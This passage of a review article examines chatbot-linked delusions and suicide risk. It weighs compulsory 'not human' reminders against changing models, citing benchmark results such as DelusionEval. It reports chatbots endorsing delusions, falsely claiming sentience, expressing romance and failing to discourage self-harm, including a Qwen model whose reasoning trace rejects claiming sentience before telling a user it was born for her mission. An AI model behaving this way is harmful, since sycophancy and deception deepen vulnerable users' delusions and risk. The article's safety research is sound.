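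A reminder may also encourage users to confide more. Campos-Castillo says that many people confide in chatbots *because* they are not human and so will not judge, tease or gossip. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), she adds that decades of research show that sharing intimate details can strengthen attachment. A reminder could therefore make the chatbot seem a safer listener and increase the user's dependence on it. It could also increase the risk to privacy, since companion apps do not have a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality.

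Each step in this argument is plausible. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* likewise notes that human-like features in a counselling chatbot can sometimes make people disclose less. But research on why people confide and how confiding affects a relationship does not establish that a pop-up increases disclosure or closeness, or that the extra closeness harms anyone.

Their third point is that reminders may cause distress. Users who get real comfort from a chatbot can also be sad that it isn't human, which researchers have recently called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius argues that reminding an isolated person that their one source of support is not human may make them feel even more alone. Sadness is closer to a harm than disclosure is, but finding that some users are sad their companion isn't human does not show how much sadder a reminder makes them, or for how long.

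The most serious claim is that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Campos-Castillo reasons that if the companion can't be reached in this reality, a user may want to leave this reality to join it. She points to the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed this wish, and to a *Washington Post* report on two teenagers who had both written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both. These accounts show that the wish exists, but they do not link it to a reminder. The chatbot itself may encourage the wish. In the exchange quoted in the California analyses, the Character.AI persona asked Sewell to "come home" to her.

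The first objection is also in tension with the other two. If a reminder tells users nothing new, it is hard to see why it would make them confide more or feel lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could answer that it brings a known fact to mind at a painful moment. That is quite possible, but supporters expect reminders to help in the same way. Both sides therefore need to find out what happens when a reminder makes people think about a fact they already know, and the answer may differ between a bored teenager and a widower.

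Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish reminders. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they call for research on when to send or pause them. The laws in New York and California leave little room for pausing, since the company must show the notice when the third hour ends even if the user is in despair.

### What an AI label changes

Yin, Jia and Wakslak provide the best-known experimental evidence that an AI label has an emotional downside, in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (*PNAS*, 2024). People described a situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either an AI or a person. The researchers separately varied which of the two they named as the source. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from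 an AI.

This supports the idea that knowing a reply came from a chatbot can make it less comforting. But the experiment measured how people felt about a reply, not whether they became lonelier or more distressed, and did not study people who had talked to the same chatbot for months. Feeling less heard may even help someone in a delusional spiral, if feeling understood is part of what makes a sycophantic chatbot convincing.

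By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a plain disclosure had no clear effect on how understood people felt. The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Yin and colleagues compared people who thought an AI had replied with people who thought a person had. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, both groups knew they were using a chatbot, and only one saw a banner saying so. A label seems to matter much more when it changes what someone believes about the source than when it repeats what they already know.

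Compulsory reminders mostly repeat what users already know. On this evidence, their average effect, good or bad, is likely to be small. They could still have a large effect on a few people, and neither experiment selected people who were isolated, suicidal or becoming psychotic.

### Software, or a mind that has awakened

New York's notice, like any plain AI disclosure, does not contradict a user who believes that the software has become conscious. Such a user may even find it most remarkable that the software is not human. Belief in a conscious AI was the most common delusional theme in the Human Line Project accounts, so it is the belief that most needs addressing.

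Campos-Castillo describes New York's notice as also stating that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", but the statute in force contains no such wording. That statement would come closer to contradicting a user who believes the AI is alive, though the user could still reply that it has emotions of another kind. California's phrase "artificially generated" has the same weakness, since a user may believe that something artificial has come to life.

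A blunt statement that the chatbot is not conscious would at least contradict the belief that it is, but it could also reinforce a suspicion of a cover-up. The user in the Stanford logs who thought that others were suppressing the truth about a suffering AI could see a denial from the company as part of the suppression. Someone in early psychosis who is searching for hidden messages might also find meaning in the timing of a pop-up.

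A more promising notice would explain the evidence that the user is relying on. It could read, "Chatbots sometimes claim to be conscious or to have chosen a user. They have written this to many people, and it is not evidence that the claim is true." A user could accept this without settling what consciousness is. It would also undermine the user's belief that the chatbot singled him out, which is central to many of the reported delusions. The notice would probably help most while the user is still unsure, because a firmly deluded user can always decide that his own chatbot is the exception.

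Østergaard's hypothesis that cognitive dissonance might trigger psychosis suggests another reason to be careful with reminders. A reminder could reduce the dissonance by settling whether the user is talking to a person, or increase it by interrupting an absorbing conversation with a fact that doesn't fit. It is unclear from the hypothesis alone which would happen.

The chatbot's own replies also matter, since a user may ask it whether the pop-up is true. According to the Assembly committee's 2025 description, a separate California bill, AB 410, would have required bots to answer truthfully any question about their nature. An honest answer has a large advantage over a timed reminder because it comes when the user wants to know.

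### Timing, wording and breaks

The content of a conversation is a better trigger for reminders than its duration, because one person may spend three harmless hours writing a story while another becomes convinced of a mission in forty minutes. A company could show the notice about consciousness when the chatbot has just claimed to be alive, and hold back a bare "not human" message when the user has just written about having nobody else. Software will misjudge some of these moments, so this approach is harder to inspect than a fixed interval. New York and California set only a maximum interval, so companies can add such notices to the compulsory ones.

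Different wording could also reduce the risk that worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. "You are not communicating with a human" takes something away from a lonely person without offering anything in its place. A version that suggested messaging a particular friend, or gave the number of a staffed helpline, would at least direct the user to human company. Suggesting a friend could hurt a user who has none to message, so the helpline would be the better choice for that user.

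A reminder is most useful to people who think the chatbot is human, such as young children, some people with dementia and anyone a bot has deceived. This makes California's rule for minors easier to defend than a rule for all adults, although most teenagers who use companion apps presumably know they are talking to software. An adult who has used the same companion for a year has the least to learn from the reminder and, if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, may be among the most upset by it.

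The prompt to take a break may be the most useful part of California's notice, because users can follow it without changing their beliefs. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is divine can still agree that it is late. If the aim is to protect sleep, the time of day matters more than the length of the session. A person who started chatting at midnight would see a prompt set for one in the morning, but under a three-hour rule would not see one until three.

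A user can close a break prompt in a second, and people who are becoming manic often feel no need for sleep. A prompt will also achieve little if the chatbot then asks another question to keep the conversation going. China's rules address part of this problem by requiring companies to offer an easy way out and forbidding them to obstruct a user who asks to leave. A company could go further and have the chatbot end the session for the night, but that would change the product, not just add a notice.

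### Learning from the laws already in force

Researchers could use the difference between New York and California law to measure the effects of reminders. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbot companies to give adults reminders that California does not require for most adults. Researchers with access to a company's records could compare how session length, late-night use and signs of crisis changed in each state around that date. The comparison would fail if the company gave users nationwide the same reminders or changed its model at the same time. Data on teenagers would be less informative because both states require reminders for them.

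A randomised trial would give a clearer answer, and companies could run one without breaking either law. Every user would receive the compulsory reminder, and a randomly chosen half would also receive a suggestion to stop for the night or the notice about chatbots that claim to be conscious. If 10% of users normally end their session within ten minutes of a reminder, and the added sentence raised this to 12%, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large companion app could easily recruit that many.

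Such a trial would test only the added sentence, because companies in New York can't lawfully withhold the compulsory reminder. Testing that reminder would require a place with no such law. Researchers there should ask participants about loneliness and distress the same evening as the session and again a week later, because a reminder could end a session sooner and still leave the person feeling worse. They should also report results separately for people who have no one else to talk to. Suicide is too rare for a trial of this size to measure, so researchers would have to measure distress and suicidal thoughts instead, with staff ready to respond to anyone who reported them.

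## Whether changing the chatbot protects users better than warning them

Instead of adding a warning, a company can train the model differently, give it extra instructions while it runs, pass worrying conversations to another model or a person, or limit session length. Doctors can also help patients change how they use a chatbot. Some newer models endorse delusions far less often than GPT-4o did, but researchers have mostly measured this by scoring replies rather than following users.

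### Replaying real conversations to newer models

Moore and a larger team built *DelusionEval* from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. They picked 589 stretches of conversation, about 19 messages long on average, in which the original chatbot had shown a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. For each of the user's messages, a newer model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. GPT-5.1 scored the reply, which was left out of the conversation used for the next message.

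The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour. The team selected these conversations because they had gone badly, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often ordinary users see these behaviours.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
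| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

On a broader measure that combines four delusional behaviours, the score for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Much of GPT-5.4's remaining score comes from talk on metaphysical themes, which is less worrying than outright agreement but could still encourage someone who thinks an AI has awakened. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and companies have since released newer ones.

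Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the small GPT-5.4 Mini did slightly better than the full GPT-5.4. When one user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 replied that this "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me", while GPT-5.4 Mini replied, "I don't actually have feelings or inner experience in the human sense." The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions but also rarely discouraged self-harm, so a chatbot that avoids endorsing delusions does not necessarily help in an emergency.

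Even GPT-5.4 did worse in longer conversations. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users with suicidal thoughts when it had up to 20 messages of history, and in 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. Only long conversations have that many earlier messages to add, so part of the rise may reflect which users talk for that long. After the team adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way, each extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points. That adjustment does not account for how ill the user had become.

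A replay can make a model look better or worse than it would be in use. GPT-4o behaved delusionally in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies, most of which came from GPT-4o. Some drop was inevitable because the team had picked the worst conversations, but the original products may also have had memory or hidden instructions that made them worse. A replay can also make a new model look worse, because the model has to continue a conversation that went wrong with another model and might never have gone that far with the new one.

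### Tests of the ChatGPT app

Most tests of this kind reach a model through its API, the interface programmers use, rather than through the app, and results can differ greatly between the two. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-4o referred simulated users to help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API.

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT through the app itself. In late August 2025 they wrote 79 messages that reflected symptoms of psychosis, such as suspicion, grandiosity and disorganised speech, and matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and style. They sent all 158 to the free version and to two paid versions, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated each answer as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

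Every version gave worse answers to the psychotic messages. Published figures for free ChatGPT differ because the researchers analysed the data in two ways. The odds of a worse rating were 26 times as high for psychotic messages when they analysed all three versions together, and 43 times as high when they analysed the free version alone. For paid GPT-5, the odds were about 9 times as high in both analyses.

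Headlines reported the odds ratio of 26 as "26 times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the event is common. If, for illustration, 5% of the answers to ordinary messages were less than fully appropriate, odds 26 times as high would mean that 58% of the answers to psychotic messages were too. That rate would still be alarming, but it would be about 12 times as high.

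The gap between free and paid versions matters because most people use the free one. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, cites OpenAI's figures of 900 million users and 50 million subscribers in an interview for *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026). People at risk of psychosis are also more likely to be poor, so those who most need a safer model may be the least able to pay for it.

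Jutla adds that there was no statistically significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which seems to contradict other tests. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants held 20-turn conversations through the app, and GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The results may be compatible, because Shen and colleagues' estimates have wide margins of error and a single message gives a sycophantic model little chance to escalate.

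OpenAI may also have changed GPT-5 between the two tests. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in mid-August 2025, and roughly the reverse in early October under the same name. A company can therefore improve or worsen a chatbot without its users or outside researchers knowing, so safety scores should include the test date as well as the model's name.

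### Replies that are safe for one user and harmful to another

A reply that is harmless to most people can reinforce the symptoms of a particular illness. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks a chatbot whether a surface is contaminated. Reassurance brings relief, which encourages the person to keep asking. A chatbot's enthusiasm for a plan that requires no sleep can have a similar effect on someone in a manic state.

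The team combined five kinds of vulnerability, including psychosis and mania, with six things a user might want, such as agreement or permission to take a risk, to create 30 simulated users. Each simulated user held three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour was most severe, and rose fastest over the conversation, with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. Newer models were safer, except for the Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest.

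The scores also suggested that reducing one kind of risk could increase another. A company that tests only for agreement with delusions might therefore miss that its chatbot has become cold or started to give endless reassurance.

The version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 adds an intervention that replaces a single concerning reply early in a conversation. According to the University of Oxford, this made the later exchanges safer. The result fits the finding by Mehta and colleagues that a chatbot's own earlier messages strongly influence its later ones. It also suggests that a company doesn't need to catch every bad reply if it catches the first few. However, the simulated users were designed to provoke failures, and nobody knows whether a real person who has just been contradicted would carry on as calmly as a simulated one.

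### Empathy without agreement

Psychiatrists have long had to respond to delusions without endorsing them or starting an argument. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, call the recommended approach non-collusive empathy. The clinician acknowledges what the person is going through without agreeing with the delusion, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help.

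Suppose a man writes that he has hardly slept for four days because the chatbot has chosen him to warn the world, and that his sister wants him to see a doctor. A reply that plays along would be, "She can't see what you see yet. Your mission matters." It sounds kind, but it confirms the delusion and sets him against his sister. A blunt reply would be, "You are delusional. I can't continue this conversation." It doesn't agree with him, but he may open another chatbot.

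A non-collusive reply could be: "Four days with hardly any sleep sounds exhausting, and it must be frightening to feel that so much depends on you. I'm a computer program, and I haven't chosen you for anything. Going without sleep can make ideas feel urgent and certain. Your sister sounds worried about you. Could you ask her to go with you to a doctor today?" This reply corrects the user's belief about the chatbot's role, which is the only part the chatbot knows about, and does not try to refute his other beliefs. It also gives him a reason to see a doctor that he can accept while still believing in his mission.

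Aquilina and colleagues tested whether six models would respond in this way. They created 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases and ran 16-turn conversations in which the user's distress grew until it included thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. They wrote two equally distressed versions of each user, only one of which had a delusion.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models did so in 53% to 61%. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B, one of the three smaller models, urged the user to seek help in 37.2% of replies when the user had no delusion, but in only 8.3% when the user had one.

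These models had detected the distress. When the team told them to assess it first, they rated it as at least moderate almost as often when the user expressed a delusion as when the user did not. But they failed to act on it once the user had explained it in delusional terms, such as by describing self-harm as having a spiritual purpose. A company that improves only its distress detection would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

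### Instructions added while the chatbot runs

Aquilina and colleagues then tried to correct the four downloadable models without retraining them. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying cut the odds of a more harmful reply by about two thirds in conversations without delusions, but hardly changed those odds when delusions were present. A permanent instruction to be careful increased referrals to help but did not clearly reduce agreement with delusions.

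The only method that clearly reduced the models' agreement with users' delusions was to have the model first judge whether the user held a delusional belief, then write itself a recommendation for how to respond. Even with this method, the model urged users to seek help less often than in the conversations without delusions. The models were also poor at detecting delusions. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly detected one in 62% of the messages that contained none, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the real ones.

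In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detection program on Reddit posts to score, from 0 to 1, how closely a message resembled posts from forums about paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. They then had a language model imitate frequent posters from these forums in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two smaller models. With GPT-5, the simulated users' scores rose by an average of 0.021 per turn. When GPT-5 also received the score for each message, the scores fell by an average of 0.019 per turn. The results for the two smaller models were similar.

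This method needs few resources and no retraining, but the result is less impressive than it looks. The score partly measures the subject of the conversation, so a chatbot could lower it by changing the subject without changing the user's belief. Several of the forums concern feelings of unreality, which people can have without believing that the world is unreal. Simulated users also tend to follow the chatbot's lead because they are language models, but a real person with a delusion may not.

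False alarms would be a serious problem at the scale of a popular chatbot. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a delusion, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 5,000. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only makes the replies a little more careful, but not if it ends the conversation or alerts a relative. Shimgekar and colleagues also point out that such a score may count as health data, so companies would need users' consent and have to prevent its use for advertising.

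### Session limits, routing and referral to people

Limiting the length of a conversation doesn't require detecting anything. Morrin and colleagues recount that Microsoft did this temporarily in 2023, after its Bing chatbot behaved strangely in a long exchange with a journalist, and acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to go wrong. A generous limit would affect few conversations, since most were short even in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

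A limit on conversation length helps only if the next conversation starts afresh, because a chatbot that remembers earlier chats could carry the delusion over. In the experiment by Aquilina and colleagues, models that summarised the conversation before each reply urged users to seek help less often than models that did not, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. Better training may make a limit less necessary. In OpenAI's own 40-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation lengthened, while the October version stayed fairly steady.

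OpenAI also uses a router, software that moves sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* points out that outside researchers cannot test this at scale. Extra reasoning alone may not help much, since it made no statistically clear difference to GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour in *DelusionEval*. In one reasoning record, a Qwen model wrote that it should not claim to be sentient, labelled the conversation a creative role-play, and then told the user that it had been born for her mission. Routing could still help if the second model has been better trained for these conversations.

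A chatbot can refer a user to a person, but it can't tell whether the user has contacted that person. In one test conversation, the simulated user said he was calling the 988 crisis line, then that he was in an ambulance, and finally that he was in hospital, while continuing to chat. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. Moore and colleagues propose letting human crisis workers join flagged chats, which would solve this problem but would need many trained staff and a detector with few false alarms.

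How a chatbot ends a conversation may also matter. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out of the room. They note that people who leave therapy early tend to do worse, and that a sudden disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt someone who was calming down. They accept that this does not show that chatbot refusals cause harm, since people may leave therapy because they are already getting worse. The possibility of harm is still a good reason to test different endings before making one compulsory.

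A safer model can seem cold even if it never refuses. Aquilina and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, although the two were about equally safe. Their human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can avoid endorsing delusions without being cold.

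When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, many users complained that its replies were colder, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. For someone who regards a chatbot as a friend or partner, losing the old model can feel like a bereavement. The Florida man who grieved for a lost ChatGPT persona is an extreme example. Companies could reduce this risk by announcing changes early and letting people save their conversations. But they can't prevent users from moving to a more agreeable chatbot from another company, and the large differences between models in *DelusionEval* suggest that one would be easy to find. This is an argument for common standards across companies.

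### What doctors can do

Doctors can act without waiting for companies, but they first need to know that a patient uses a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues conclude from the Vanderbilt records that routinely asking patients about AI use seems justified. Aquilina and colleagues recommend also asking how the chatbot responded to the patient's unusual beliefs, particularly spiritual ones, which drew the most harmful replies in their simulations. Such questions might have helped doctors find the manic Danish patient's chat log months earlier.

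The man Shah and Morrin treated after he had taken several drugs had a written care plan for his devices that said "no ChatGPT". The hospital considered this a way to calm his surroundings, like reducing noise. Staff also taught him about the limits of medical information from AI. He agreed to keep the restriction after he went home, and his partner supported it. He later recognised that the chatbot had amplified his ideas. But he had also stopped taking drugs, recovered his sleep and received medication and therapy, so nobody can tell how much the restriction helped.

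A total ban suits a short crisis better than ordinary life, since many people need AI for work or study. For the longer term, a doctor and patient could agree on a digital safety plan while the patient is well, much as they might agree on what to do if the patient stops sleeping. The patient could agree to switch off the chatbot's memory, stop chatting after a set time in the evening, and let a named relative ask to see the conversations. The plan could also list the patient's early signs of illness, and the patient would stop chatting if they appeared. The 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him to skip doses made a similar agreement with his doctors. Patients need full insight at the moment of danger to act on a warning, but not to follow a plan they agreed to earlier, because somebody else can remind them of it.

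No trial has tested such plans. They also can't reach people who have not yet seen a doctor, including most people at the start of a first episode.

### Comparing scores for replies with effects on people

The evidence for changing chatbots looks much stronger than the evidence for warnings, but researchers measured the two differently. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions 35 percentage points less often than GPT-4o, while banners warning about sycophancy lowered people's trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. These figures aren't comparable because researchers mostly score chatbots on what they write, but scored the banners on how people responded. Warnings would also score very well if researchers only checked whether their text was accurate.

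The automatic judges add some uncertainty. In *DelusionEval*, one OpenAI model scored others, and in earlier checks its scoring method matched the human majority on 77.9% of judgements. Errors of that size could not plausibly explain a fall from 36.7% to 1.2%, but they could explain small differences between models. Aquilina and colleagues repeated their analysis with a different judge and reached the same main conclusions.

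The best available comparison in people comes from studies of ordinary quarrels. Cheng and colleagues found that a less agreeable chatbot left people clearly less sure they had been in the right, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear effect from warning banners. These were separate experiments on ordinary adults, but they measured much the same thing, and their results favour changing the chatbot by a wide margin.

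No trial in people with psychosis has compared a changed chatbot with a warning on outcomes such as relapse, sleep or hospital admission. Better replies may help them less than the quarrel experiments suggest if the illness is already advanced, or more if the chatbot's early agreement turns a suspicion into a conviction. Morrin and colleagues propose that doctors report suspected cases and that consenting patients donate their chat logs, which researchers would link to records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Those records would be far more informative if a company first gave a new model to a randomly chosen half of its users, because any difference in admissions between the halves could then be attributed to the model.
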